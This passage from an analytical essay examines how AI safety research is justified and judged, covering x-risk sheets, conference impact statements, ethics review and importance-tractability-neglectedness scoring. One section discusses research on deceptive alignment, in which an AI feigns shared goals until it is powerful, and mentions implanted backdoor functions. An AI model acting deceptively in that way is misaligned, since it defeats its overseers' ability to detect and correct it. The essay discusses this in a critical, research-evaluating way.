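The later data cast more doubt on the project's counterfactual impact. On Karger and colleagues' trend line, a model with 100 more points on Chatbot Arena has a Brier score about 0.03 lower, which is slightly more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the superforecasters. They extrapolated that models could match superforecasters through general progress, although their range for the computing power needed spans a factor of almost 900. If general progress brings good forecasts anyway, forecasting research only makes them available somewhat earlier. A benchmark may still be valuable, because leaders need evidence of how far to trust a forecast, but Zou and colleagues didn't base their argument on this.

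### The argument about box-ticking

The Autocast sheet attracted criticism almost immediately. *Safetywashing* (Scholl, 2022), a July 2022 post on the online forum LessWrong, proposed its title as a word for making a project look more helpful to AI safety than it is. Scholl modeled the word on "greenwashing", which means making a company look kinder to the environment than it is. Scholl's example was a company that planned to train AI models to operate every software interface in the world and described this as the "safest path to general intelligence."

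In the comments, Dan H, writing as one of the form's creators, recommended x-risk sheets as a remedy. Researchers who claim to reduce existential risk would have to explain their thinking and collect evidence that they aren't just advancing capabilities. As an example, Dan H linked to the Autocast paper, which the team had posted the day before.

A user called Bird Concept replied that the form resembled the safety questionnaires for undergraduate psychology experiments. Most students, Bird Concept said, had run the study they wanted, then adjusted their answers just before the deadline so that the faculty would approve it. Bird Concept quoted the Autocast sheet's claim about helping political leaders, and argued that at this level of abstraction most AI researchers could find some unlikely case in which their work reduces existential risk. Bird Concept added that if the form became common,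 researchers with nothing to contribute to safety would feel pressure to claim that they had something. Bird Concept had spent about two years building a platform for forecasting questions about AI before deciding that the work didn't really matter for alignment.

TW123, a user who worked for Hendrycks but was not writing on his behalf, replied that people would indeed exploit questionnaires, but expected them to exploit blog posts, social influence and vagueness much more. Without the sheet, TW123 argued, the team would still have published the forecasting paper and could have told each funder a different story about its relevance to safety. A written answer is the same for every reader, and critics can challenge it point by point. TW123 also noted that Bird Concept hadn't explained what was unconvincing about the answer.

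The sheet's path to impact is as loose as Bird Concept suggested, since a team that built a better search engine could also claim to help leaders understand the world, avoid wars and slow the development of AI weapons. The answers on capabilities are closer to what TW123 described. Zou and colleagues wrote down why they left box 13 empty and when researchers should stop, so other people can argue with their reading of the IQ data or propose an experiment.

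TW123's defence depends on somebody checking the sheets' answers. TW123 hoped funders and reviewers would examine the evidence for each answer, and conceded that no form could help if they only looked at which boxes were ticked. TW123 was also somewhat worried about requiring sheets at every conference, and preferred to require them only for papers that claim to be about AI safety or seek funding for it.

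Dan H wrote that "we now include these x-risk sheets in our papers", and both sheets in this section come from teams that included Hendrycks and Mazeika. The sheets are therefore evidence that the form's creators followed their own advice, but not that unconnected researchers found the form useful enough to adopt.

### A claim of traction on deceptive AI

*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) has a much bolder sheet. The paper describes methods for finding out what a language model represents internally and for changing its behaviour. To find a direction that corresponds to honesty, for example, the researchers told a model to pretend to be either an honest or a dishonest person making statements about the world. They recorded the model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, in each case. They subtracted one list from the other for each of up to 128 pairs and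 calculated the direction that best accounted for the differences. A new text is scored by how far the model's activity points in that direction. Shifting the activity along the same direction can make the model's answers more or less honest.

The team used methods of this kind to raise a model's score by 18.1 percentage points on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. Zou and colleagues claimed more in the sheet, writing that "we now have traction on deceptive alignment", in which an AI pretends to share people's goals until it is powerful enough to pursue its own. They called deceptive alignment historically the most intractable way for AI to go rogue and, in answer to question 4, stated that the work directly reduces existential risk from rogue AI.

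Their reason was that they could influence whether an AI lies. This is relevant to deceptive alignment, but the experiment is much easier than the real problem. The researchers knew when the model was being dishonest because they had told it to be. A deceptively aligned AI would behave well throughout the tests, so nobody would have labelled examples of its deception to learn from. The direction for lying on request might also reveal lies the model tells for its own reasons, but the experiment can't establish this. For a closer test, one team could train a model to hide a goal, and a second team could look for the goal without being told what it was or whether there was one.

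The paper's appendix gives another reason for caution. Misleading prompts reduced the accuracy of the researchers' readings on TruthfulQA from 53.9% to 37.9% for a model with 7 billion parameters. Taking the reading partway through the word "truthfulness" in the prompt almost eliminated the drop, with accuracy at 52.4% for the ordinary prompt and 51.8% for the misleading one. But they could identify this better position only because they knew the right answers. On a test of science questions, the misleading prompts reduced accuracy wherever the researchers took the reading.

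Zou and colleagues answered that they were not broadly improving general capabilities, because their method adjusts the behaviour of a fixed underlying model. This is plausible, but a model that gives more correct answers on TruthfulQA is also more useful to its owner. Hendrycks and Mazeika had classed accuracy as a capability and honesty as a safety goal, so the 18.1 points could include improvements in both.

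In answer to question 10, Zou and colleagues suggested that work like theirs might make people less concerned about deceptive alignment, and that developers or countries might then race harder. This harm would come from people's confidence in the method, whether or not the method works. The benefit may outweigh the harm if the sheet's strong claim of traction is right, but if that claim is exaggerated, the world gets the harm without the benefit, and the sheet has contributed to it. A funder could therefore treat an overstated answer to question 3 as a risk in itself.

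### Measuring capabilities across models

Instead of asking authors about externalities, one can check whether scores on a safety benchmark rise with general capabilities across many models, as Hendrycks and Mazeika did for anomaly detection. They returned to the idea with Richard Ren and other colleagues in a 2024 paper also called *Safetywashing*. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, credit it with showing that apparent progress in safety can be entangled with general capability.

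Wang and colleagues audited four benchmarks for the safety of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks using software tools. In R-Judge, one of the four, a model reads records of what other agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. Wang and colleagues compared 20 models' results on R-Judge with their scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The rank correlation was 0.71 when they graded R-Judge by balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records, but 0.16 when they graded it by specificity, the share of safe records that a model labels safe. An author could therefore present R-Judge as closely tied to capabilities or almost independent of them by choosing how to grade the same answers.

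The choice of models matters just as much. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between specificity and MMLU on the first nine models they tested, but it fell to 0.16 when they had tested twenty. The correlation between R-Judge and AgentHarm, a benchmark of whether agents carry out harmful tasks, was −0.64 for seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but 0.02 for eighteen. When they drew seven of the eighteen at random, about a quarter of the draws produced a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

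In the ForecastBench paper, Karger and colleagues report a p-value of 0.046 for the correlation with computing power. Under the standard test, a correlation of that size with that p-value implies a sample of only about nine models, so the correlation could easily change as researchers add more. The link with general capability is better supported. Karger and colleagues found it with 17 models using Chatbot Arena scores, and Lee and colleagues found a correlation of about the same strength with 23 models using a different index.

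A weak correlation with capabilities doesn't prove that a benchmark measures safety, either. Of the 18 models that completed three of the benchmarks, Llama 3.1 8B had the best safety score on AgentHarm, although it was among the weakest on a test of difficult science questions. AgentHarm scores an agent that tries to do harm and fails the same as one that refuses. Some of the model's apparent safety may therefore be incompetence, and would disappear if its developer made it more capable.

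## Required impact statements at machine learning conferences

Researchers filled in all the x-risk sheets discussed so far voluntarily. The best evidence of what researchers write when a form is compulsory comes from the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a leading machine learning conference. In 2020 it required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact.

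### What NeurIPS asked for

*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) reports that NeurIPS required authors to describe the potential impact of their work, "including its ethical aspects and future societal consequences", and to cover both positive and negative outcomes. The statement didn't count towards the page limit. Authors who foresaw no consequences could say so with a single sentence supplied by NeurIPS.

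It was unclear how a poor impact statement would affect a paper's chances of acceptance at NeurIPS. The conference said in its FAQ that it would not reject a paper solely because of its statement, but warned in its call for papers that it might reject one on ethical grounds. Reviewers could flag a paper for separate ethics reviewers to examine. Nanayakkara and colleagues think the statements may have influenced which papers reviewers flagged, but NeurIPS published little about this. About 9% of submissions had no statement, and NeurIPS required one only in the final versions of accepted papers.

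### What the authors wrote

*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) analysed the statements in all 1,898 accepted papers, mostly by computer. The mean length was 169 words and the median 138. To find authors who had effectively opted out, the researchers read the 361 statements of 60 words or fewer and assumed that anything longer was a real attempt. They counted 185 opt-outs (10%), including 45 ambiguous cases. The opt-out rate was 25% for theory papers and 24% for optimization papers, but 2% for applications and 1% for the social aspects of machine learning.

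These figures don't measure how much of the rest was boilerplate, because a 70-word statement containing only platitudes would count as an attempt. However, "not applicable" may be an honest answer for a paper that proves a theorem.

Ashurst and colleagues counted synonyms to estimate roughly how often authors discussed harms. Synonyms of "positive" appeared in 90% of the statements and synonyms of "negative" in 80%, with averages of 4.6 and 3.6 per statement. Synonyms of "limitation" appeared in only 37%. The researchers call this a crude proxy, since an author may describe a benefit, such as a medical use, without using any positive word. The count also treats a definite harm the same as a remark that all technology has negative uses.

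Nanayakkara and colleagues instead read 300 statements in random order. Nanayakkara sorted passages into themes, and all three researchers met periodically to check the sorting. They stopped when further statements added little, then counted how many of the 300 mentioned selected themes. Efficiency appeared in 30%, bias and fairness in 24%, robustness and reliability in 21%, privacy in 19%, the environment in 10%, and effects on jobs and work in 6%. A statement counted towards the 19% whether its author promised to protect privacy or warned of surveillance, so these figures aren't rates of admitted harm. Neither study measured the share of statements that named a specific harm.

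Authors mentioned who might be affected in 64% of the 300 statements, though sometimes they named only a broad field such as healthcare. They mentioned when the effects might occur in only 10%, and hardly ever more precisely than "immediately" or "in the long run". They indicated who should act to prevent harm in 24%.

The statements varied widely in quality. One team explained that its algorithm could plan for thousands of cases at once, which might encourage health services to replace community health workers with automated calls. Another listed benefits and then conceded that any reinforcement learning method might have military uses. Some authors said their work had no negative impacts. Another team argued that its method was unlikely to help anyone misuse existing technology because it only improved on that technology. Hendrycks and Mazeika defended the efficiency gains in Jiminy Cricket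 in much the same way.

Ashurst and colleagues cite a survey of NeurIPS authors in which the vast majority had spent less than two hours on their impact statement, and just under half had spent less than an hour. The longest statement, at 4,337 words, accompanied OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3 and covered misuse, fairness and energy use in detail. Some of that paper's authors had worked mainly on these questions, but most teams have no one who does.

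### From a statement to a checklist

NeurIPS dropped the compulsory section after one year. Its organisers had surveyed authors and concluded that authors wanted more guidance and flexibility. They replaced the section with a checklist on reproducibility, research ethics and social impact, including a question about whether authors had discussed potential negative impacts. NeurIPS (2021) told authors to answer yes, no or "n/a" and to point to the relevant part of the paper. Authors could add a justification of one or two sentences. NeurIPS also asked reviewers to use the checklist as one factor in their evaluations, and NeurIPS (2022) repeated this instruction.

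The checklist was quicker to complete and covered more subjects, but readers learn only where to look from a "yes". Any discussion of harms now counted towards the page limit. NeurIPS allowed an extra page to compensate, but as Ashurst and colleagues observe, authors could use it for something else. They also warn that it is harder to monitor what authors write about harms when it can appear anywhere in the paper.

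The rule has hardly changed since. NeurIPS (2025) and NeurIPS (2026) require the checklist but no separate section on broader impacts, although authors should still consider possible harms. NeurIPS also has a code of ethics and can reject work that violates it.

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) kept the compulsory impact statement for 2026 but made the requirement very easy to satisfy. Authors whose work has only consequences that are "well established when advancing the field of machine learning" may copy two stock sentences from the call for papers. The second states that the work has many potential consequences, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". ICML encourages authors to consider whether they have more to discuss, and warns that the statement will be visible if a reviewer later flags the paper. Ethics reviewers can't reject a paper,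 but the conference's chairs can in extreme cases.

A form with such a default gives the reader almost no information about the authors who use it. They may have thought hard and found nothing unusual, or spent a minute pasting in the sentences before the deadline.

One remedy is to check the answers before submission. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant (2024)* describes an experiment in which a language model checked NeurIPS authors' checklists, usually making four to six specific points about each of the 15 answers. Some authors appear to have improved their papers because of this feedback, though the study could not establish causation. Of 52 authors who gave feedback on the assistant, 20 complained of inaccuracy and 14 thought it was too strict. Today's models would probably make fewer mistakes, but authors can still ignore their feedback.

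### What authors change after an objection

Authors cannot ignore reviewers as easily, at least until the reviewers have made their decision. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) examined what happens after that decision at a third conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which publishes its reviews even for rejected papers. Reviewers had raised ethics flags on 2,498 submissions, of which 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. The researchers searched for later public versions of those 1,857 papers, confirmed 446 matches by hand, and compared each with the original to see how its authors had dealt with the objection.

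| Change related to the ethics flag | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None that the researchers could observe | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly in wording, such as a longer discussion of harms | 153 | 34% |
| In the methods, the procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

The last group includes teams that removed personal identifiers, added safety evaluations or restricted access to their data. Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers and found that authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version. Usually only one of a paper's three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern. The researchers recommend that authors confidentially disclose earlier flags when they resubmit a paper.

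The 17% is an imperfect measure of the flags' effect. Some teams might have made the same changes anyway, and some objections may have been mistaken. The sample excludes projects that authors abandoned because of a flag. It also excludes accepted papers, whose authors may have made more changes because they still had to satisfy the reviewers. But for rejected papers, the results are a reason not to take an author's promises to a reviewer at face value.

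Part of the problem is that reviewers usually see a paper only after its authors have collected the data and run most of the experiments. An x-risk sheet in the appendix of a finished paper has the same disadvantage.

### A form tied to money

Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review starts earlier than conference impact statements do. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the review's first year, when it covered proposals that an AI institute at the university already wanted to fund. The institute did not release a grant until the researchers had completed the review.

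Applicants wrote a statement, usually about a page long, on the risks their project posed to society. At first many of them named a risk and argued that it was unlikely, so the organisers added a second part. It required applicants to state principles for how researchers in their field should reduce such risks, and to turn those principles into specific design decisions. At least two members of a faculty panel read each proposal. The panel's members came from departments ranging from computer science to anthropology and philosophy, and they could ask for a written response or a meeting.

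The panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for smaller seed grants. It asked all six large projects and ten seed projects, 39% of the total, to respond to its concerns. Three seed projects went through more than one round. The panel eventually supported every proposal, although at least one member had wanted to veto several.

A team developing AI tutors, for example, claimed that its system would help teachers rather than replace them. The panel asked which features would make that true, and the team committed to designing the system for classrooms with a teacher present. Another team was working on sensors that detect stress at work, which an oppressive employer could use for surveillance. After a meeting and a written reply that dealt only with data protection, that team promised to explain the design's privacy protections in all its papers. Such a promise alone would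 probably count as a change in wording under Nishi and colleagues' scheme, even though the panel could have delayed the funding.

Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the leaders of the 35 seed projects and received responses from 23. Of the respondents, 58% said the process had influenced the design of their research. Among those the panel had asked to respond to its comments, 67% said so, which means that many who passed at the first attempt also reported an influence. They may have learned something from writing the statement and reading the panel's comments, or they may have overstated the influence.

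Interviews with 16 researchers support a more cautious conclusion. Four could name something concrete they had changed, and one of these was considering reorganising the whole project around privacy. Six were too early in their projects to name a change but expected the review to influence them. Five believed it had changed nothing. The last said it might have changed something, but the panel's concerns were about data collection, which the team had already finished.

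All these results are self-reports from researchers who had just received money through the process. Bernstein and colleagues did not measure attitudes beforehand and had no comparison group, and some participants had applied partly because of the ethics review. The study also has evidence that doesn't depend on the researchers' memories. On 26 of the 35 seed proposals, the panel raised an ethical issue that the applicants had not mentioned. Some of those issues may have been minor, but none would have been raised if the applicants had only filled in a form that nobody read critically.

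One engineer recalled that the team spent two hours thinking of bad uses for its technology because it didn't want to embarrass itself in front of the panel. Many NeurIPS authors spent almost as long, but this team knew that specific people would read the result and reply.

Several large public funders also require applicants to describe the impact of their research, but a financial incentive alone doesn't make applicants candid. Carina Prunkl and colleagues point out in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) that the funders' criteria tend to focus on public benefit, so applicants have little incentive to mention harms.

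### How far the evidence applies to existential risk

A funder of existential risk research could copy much of the Stanford process. It could read the x-risk sheet before the project starts, return vague answers for revision, and make promises conditions of the grant. The team with the invented test for hidden goals might receive half of its $1 million at first and the rest once an AI company had agreed to try the test. That agreement would be evidence about adoption, which the team had given a 30% chance. Withholding half the grant would also give the team a reason to keep its promises after the project was approved, which ICLR authors no longer had once the reviewers had decided.

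The incentives also differ. The conferences and the Stanford panel wanted researchers to admit to harms, and the usual failing was to leave them out or play them down. Applicants for existential risk funding are also trying to show that their work prevents a catastrophe, so they have a reason to exaggerate both the danger and the benefit, especially when money depends on the answer. A critical reader can allow for such exaggeration, but neither the NeurIPS studies nor the Stanford study tested whether reviewers can recognise it.

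The subject matter is also different. The themes that Nanayakkara and colleagues counted did not include human extinction or the loss of control over AI. The code of ethics in the 2026 NeurIPS handbook asks researchers to consider whether people could use their technology to injure or kill, but it does not distinguish a danger to a few people from a danger to everyone. Reviewers of ordinary projects can also draw on experience, whereas nobody has comparable experience of which safety techniques prevent an AI catastrophe. For example, a Stanford team that planned to train models on satellite data could promise to test them in Africa because researchers already knew that such models might work less well in some parts of the world.

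The Stanford panel gave researchers little help in judging the size of even familiar harms. Its members scored their concern about each proposal from 1 to 5 but did not show applicants the scores. A medical researcher complained that the hard part was judging how important an ethical concern was, and whether the benefits outweighed it. The panel did not need an exact answer because the institute had already chosen which projects it wanted to fund, and the panel only had to decide whether each project's precautions were adequate. A funder with more acceptable proposals than money also has to decide which of them would reduce the risk most.

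## Importance, tractability and neglectedness scores

Many funders choose which problems to work on before they compare projects, usually with the ITN framework. Under this framework, a problem deserves extra work if it is important (solving it would do a lot of good), tractable (extra work would make progress) and neglected (few people are working on it).

In *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, 80,000 Hours credits the framework to Coefficient Giving, a funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, which grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell. The original version was informal. 80,000 Hours turned it into a calculation with help from the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research group at Oxford, and particularly from Owen Cotton-Barratt. The main change, announced in *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* (2017), was to redefine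 tractability, previously a qualitative score, as the percentage of a problem that people would solve by doubling the resources they devote to it.

### How the three factors multiply

With that definition, the three factors are fractions:

good done per extra dollar = (good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra dollar)

Importance is good done divided by % of problem solved, tractability is % of problem solved divided by % increase in resources, and neglectedness is % increase in resources divided by extra dollars. Multiplying the three cancels "% of problem solved" and "% increase in resources", which leaves good done per extra dollar.

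In an invented example, completely solving a problem would remove 500 basis points of existential risk, each doubling of resources solves 2% of the problem, and the world now spends $100 million on it. Doubling that spending would remove 2% of the 500 basis points, or 10 basis points. An extra $1 million is 1% of a doubling, so it seems to remove 0.1 basis points.

The true figure is slightly higher because returns diminish. If every doubling of spending solves the same amount, the next $100 million achieves as much as the $200 million after that, and the first $1 million of a doubling contributes more than 1% of its effect. The exact share is log₂(101/100), or about 1.44%. The extra $1 million therefore removes about 0.14 basis points, at a cost of roughly $7 million per basis point. At $200 million of spending, the cost doubles to about $14 million per basis point.

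| Input changed | Risk removed by an extra $1 million | Cost per basis point |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.14 bp | $7 million |
| Solving the problem removes 50 bp instead of 500 | 0.014 bp | $70 million |
| A doubling solves 10% instead of 2% | 0.72 bp | $1.4 million |
| The world spends $10 million instead of $100 million | 1.4 bp | $730,000 |
| The world spends $1 billion instead of $100 million | 0.014 bp | $69 million |

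A tenfold error in any input changes the answer about tenfold, but some inputs are much easier to check than others. Researchers can at least try to count current spending. 80,000 Hours considers tractability the hardest factor to estimate because it requires anticipating the future. For problems that need new techniques, 80,000 Hours usually relies on judgement calls.

The full 500 basis points are also unattainable in practice. At 2% per doubling, solving the whole problem would take 50 doublings and cost about 10²³ dollars. Even ten doublings, which would bring spending to about $100 billion, would solve only a fifth of it. "Solving the problem" serves as a unit for measuring progress, and 80,000 Hours notes that estimators could just as well use the value of solving 10% of a problem, if they do so consistently.

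### Adding points instead of multiplying

Problems differ enormously on these factors. According to 80,000 Hours, the world spends about $300 billion a year on global health but less than $100 million on factory farming. To keep the numbers manageable, 80,000 Hours converts each factor into points on a logarithmic scale, where two extra points mean ten times as much. Estimators can then add the scores instead of multiplying the factors, because log(AB) = log(A) + log(B).

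On these scales, a problem scores 14 for importance if solving it would reduce extinction risk by 1%, and 16 if it would reduce the risk by 10%. It scores 4 for tractability if doubling the resources devoted to it would solve 1% of the problem, and 6 for neglectedness if the world spends $100 million a year on it.

| Factor | Value | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | 5% less risk | 15.4 |
| Tractability | 2% per doubling | 4.6 |
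| Neglectedness | $100 million a year | 6 |
| Total | | 26 |

80,000 Hours also gives a way to convert totals back into impact. At 28 points, one extra person working on the problem reduces existential risk by 0.001%, so at 26 points one extra person reduces it by 0.0001%, or 0.01 basis points. The neglectedness scale treats 1,000 full-time staff as equivalent to $100 million, or $100,000 per person. An extra $1 million therefore reduces the risk by 0.1 basis points, the same result as the cruder of the two calculations above.

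80,000 Hours advises against relying on these absolute figures and prefers to compare problems by the difference between their total scores. It is reasonably confident that one problem is better to work on than another if it scores at least four points higher, which is a factor of 100. It considers a difference of three points or fewer a close call, although three points is a factor of about 30.

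Even this may be optimistic. If each score is typically wrong by two points and the errors are independent, the gap between two totals, which depends on six scores, is typically wrong by about five points. A four-point gap is good evidence only if the scores are considerably more accurate than that, or if the same errors affect both problems and cancel out.

Points also make large mistakes easy to miss. In one of its own examples, 80,000 Hours gives a problem with $10 billion of annual spending 4 points for neglectedness instead of the 2 points listed in its table. The 2 extra points make the problem seem ten times more neglected.

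Comparing very different problems also requires judgements about how to weigh different kinds of benefit. 80,000 Hours gives 14 points both for cutting extinction risk by 1% and for saving a billion years of healthy life every year. It calls such trade-offs "extremely uncertain", and people with different values could reasonably choose others. A funder who compares only existential risks can avoid these trade-offs by measuring everything in basis points of risk reduction.

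80,000 Hours used to publish a total score for each problem. According to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*, the totals for ten areas implied that reducing risks from AI was over a thousand times more promising than improving health in developing countries. 80,000 Hours doesn't believe the largest differences in its scores are real. A very high total may come from an unnoticed mistake, and work on a problem that seems unimportant may turn out to be useful in unexpected ways.

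The scoring tables are still on its website, with a warning that they are not fully up to date, but it now seems to give the totals less prominence. *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, its profile of AI risk, rates the problem "highest priority" and gives the factors in ordinary units, putting the risk at around 10% over the next 100 years and spending at around $50 million. Readers can dispute those figures more easily than they can dispute a score of 15 or 7. *Importance, Neglectedness, Tractability*, an introduction to the framework for newcomers to effective altruism, describes it as an equation that very few people try to solve.

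### Rating research directions

Funders of AI safety research have usually chosen their problem already and need to choose among ways of working on it. Hendrycks and Mazeika, in the paper that introduced the x-risk sheet, rate twelve research directions from one to three dots each for importance, tractability and neglectedness.

| Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability | Directions |
|---|---|---|---|
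| 3 | 3 | 2 | honest AI; making AI averse to power; moral decision-making |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | machine learning for cyberdefence |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | improving leaders' judgement |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | AI that does moral philosophy; cooperative AI |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | anomaly detection; trojans |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | adversarial robustness |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | interpretable uncertainty |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | transparency |

Nine of the twelve directions have the top rating for importance and the other three have two dots, so their order depends mostly on the other two factors. This is partly because Hendrycks and Mazeika were unlikely to include research they considered unimportant. Because the importance ratings vary so little, a funder can't tell from the table whether honest AI would remove ten times as much risk as anomaly detection or the same amount.

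Hendrycks and Mazeika define importance as the amount of risk reduced "assuming substantial progress", and neglectedness as how underexplored a problem is. They expect researchers to neglect problems that lie outside their skills, concern the far future or don't seem respectable. They define tractability as the progress people would probably make with additional resources, and expect it to be higher where researchers are improving on measurable benchmarks.

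These definitions are reasonable for discussing priorities, but their terms don't cancel when multiplied, as the terms in 80,000 Hours' definitions do. "Additional resources" could mean one more team or twice as many teams. A rater who imagines one more team will find small fields more tractable, because one team makes more difference there, and will then give the same fields a higher score again for neglectedness.

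*Open Problems in AI X-Risk* (Woodside and Hendrycks, 2022) gives reasons for many of its ratings, and the reasons for power aversion count the same fact in its favour twice. Power aversion gets three dots for neglectedness because only a handful of people were working on it. Under tractability, Woodside and Hendrycks write that there is plenty of "low-hanging fruit" because almost nobody has worked on it. They still gave it only two dots for tractability because it depends on AI that makes sequences of decisions, a less developed area of machine learning at the time.

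The reasons given for the scores also show that the meaning of a dot varies. Woodside and Hendrycks estimate that about three times as many people work on interpretable uncertainty as on anomaly detection, and the neglectedness scores of the two areas differ by one dot. Anomaly detection and adversarial robustness also differ by one dot, but the evidence for that difference is a roughly tenfold gap in citations between leading papers. Woodside and Hendrycks give three dots both to moral philosophy by AI, which they say no one is working on, and to power aversion, which a handful of people are working on.

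### Why the dots should not be added

80,000 Hours can add its points because each point stands for the same multiple. Nobody has defined what a dot stands for, so the dots form an ordinal scale, which shows only order. Adding dots is like adding a runner's finishing positions in three races, which ignores whether the runner lost by a second or an hour.

The ranking can depend on arbitrary choices about how to combine the dots and how large a difference each dot represents. If a funder adds the dots, anomaly detection and AI that does moral philosophy tie at seven. If the funder multiplies them, anomaly detection ranks higher, 12 to 9. But if a field with three dots for neglectedness were a hundred times smaller than one with two, moral philosophy would probably come out far ahead. Hendrycks and Mazeika don't add up the dots, but readers who want a ranking will be tempted to.

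Some comparisons don't depend on how a funder converts dots into numbers. Honest AI has more dots than anomaly detection on one factor and at least as many on the others, so it scores higher under any conversion that gives more dots a higher value. If the ratings are right, this supports preferring honest AI, but it doesn't determine how strong the preference should be.

A funder who wants a total can replace the dots with quantities. It is easiest to start with the number of researchers in each field, then guess what twice as many would accomplish. This takes more work, but the guesses would have a definite meaning, and someone could correct them.

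### Whether the 2022 ratings still fit

Hendrycks and Mazeika describe their ratings as rough estimates that will probably change as research continues. The neglectedness ratings are likely to go out of date first, because they depend on how much other people are currently doing. If returns are logarithmic and a field grows tenfold, the value of an extra dollar falls by about 90%, even if the problem is still as important and difficult as before.

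Woodside and Hendrycks wrote that the neglectedness of honest AI would "probably decrease soon" because it was easy to interest machine learning researchers in the idea. The following year, Zou and colleagues, including Hendrycks, published work on finding and changing a model's internal representation of honesty. One paper can't establish how much the field has grown, but a funder should now check whether honest AI still merits three dots for neglectedness, starting with a count of the teams working on it.

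Some tractability ratings also rest on conditions that have changed. In 2022, one reason for caution about the tractability of power aversion was the state of AI that makes sequences of decisions. By 2026, Wang and colleagues could test 20 models on benchmarks for the safety of AI agents, so researchers now have far more suitable systems to experiment on. That removes one obstacle, but it doesn't make anyone more willing to deploy an AI that avoids power, and Woodside and Hendrycks list the objection that no army would want one.

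They rated the tractability of transparency research at one dot, partly because researchers had failed to use transparency tools to find special functions that another person had implanted in a model. Others can test whether this is still true. If independent teams can now find such functions reliably, the rating should rise to two dots. Higher tractability could offset the drop in neglectedness as the field grows, so a crowded area can become a better place to work if researchers have just found a method that works.

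### Whether neglectedness adds anything

A more basic objection to the framework is that anyone who can fill in all three factors already knows the answer. In the invented example, the three inputs imply that an extra $1 million would solve 0.029% of the problem. Multiplying that by 500 basis points gives 0.14 basis points, without using a neglectedness score. A funder who can estimate directly what the next $1 million would achieve doesn't need to know how much others are spending.

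Neglectedness matters because of diminishing returns. People tend to take the best opportunities first, so a field that has already received a lot of money has probably used them up. Where returns don't diminish, other people's spending is not a reason to avoid a field. A neglected field may even be a worse choice if it lacks the data and trained staff that a project needs.

Defenders can reply that the three questions are easier to answer than the one they replace. Most people have no idea what fraction of the AI safety problem another $1,000 would solve. They may have some idea of what would happen if the field had twice as many researchers, because they can picture which research would go faster. They can also check each answer for plausibility before multiplying. This is a good argument for using the scores to assess a broad field when there are no specific proposals to consider. It is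 weaker when the funder has a proposal and a budget, since it is easier to picture what that team would do than what a field twice the size would do.

The factors also affect each other. 80,000 Hours gives the example of ageing, which accounts for almost two thirds of ill health worldwide but gets little direct research, partly because many scientists think it is very hard to solve. The formula holds whether or not the factors are related, but a funder should find out why a problem is neglected before treating the neglect as a point in the problem's favour.

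### Where a problem begins and ends

Funders can change the scores by redrawing the boundaries of a problem. 80,000 Hours warns that carefully chosen narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones. For example, malaria looks more pressing than global health because it is an especially promising part of global health. In the extreme case, someone could name a problem that nobody spends anything on, such as helping one particular poor person, and the third fraction would become infinite. 80,000 Hours therefore assumes that the world already spends at least $1 million on any problem unless a thorough search shows otherwise.

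Broad definitions can inflate a score too. Suppose the estimator expands the invented problem to include related dangers worth another 2,000 basis points, which nobody knows how to reduce. Importance rises from 500 to 2,500 basis points. If the estimator leaves tractability at 2%, an extra $1 million seems to do five times as much good, although it would pay for the same research. The estimator has to lower tractability to 0.4% to cancel the change. Estimators can easily forget this adjustment when a problem has a vague name such as "preparing for advanced AI".

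Similar errors occur when the estimator measures the importance of a broad goal but counts only the people who use a particular label for their work. 80,000 Hours counts only direct effort, meaning work that people do to solve the problem, because indirect effort proved impractical to measure. Most progress against ageing, for example, probably comes from biomedical researchers studying something else. The method works if estimators also lower the tractability score, as 80,000 Hours does, because doubling a small direct effort will not achieve much if other researchers have already tried the promising approaches.

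The AI safety ratings also have unclear boundaries between research areas. In a comment for the Alignment Newsletter on an earlier list of problems, Hendrycks explained that he and his colleagues had avoided a broad call for "interpretability" and picked out more tractable and neglected parts of it, such as making models honest. That was probably good advice to researchers, but an applicant whose project fits two areas will naturally choose the one with higher ratings. For example, a project that reads honesty from a model's internal activity could count as honest AI, which has three dots for neglectedness and two for tractability, or as transparency, which has one for each.

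### Thresholds and problems with no plan

80,000 Hours thinks returns within a problem area most likely diminish logarithmically, so each doubling of resources achieves about the same amount. Some research doesn't follow this pattern. Suppose a method for checking an AI's goals becomes reliable only after $150 million of work, and unfinished versions are useless. If people have already spent $100 million, another $1 million achieves nothing by itself, while another $50 million solves the problem.

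Nobody knows where such a threshold is, and this uncertainty can make expected progress logarithmic again. Suppose estimators think that the threshold lies between $100 million and $100 billion, and that each doubling in between is equally likely to reach it. There are about ten doublings, so each has a 10% chance of solving the problem. Progress will come all at once, but each doubling has the same expected return. 80,000 Hours scores a 10% chance of solving the problem the same as a guaranteed 10% reduction in it.

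That reply fails when people do have information about the threshold. For example, an agreement between AI companies might have no value until the last major company signs it, or an experiment might take ten years no matter how many people work on it. Estimators then have to model the threshold itself, because the resources needed to solve one more percent of the problem depend on how close the work is to the threshold.

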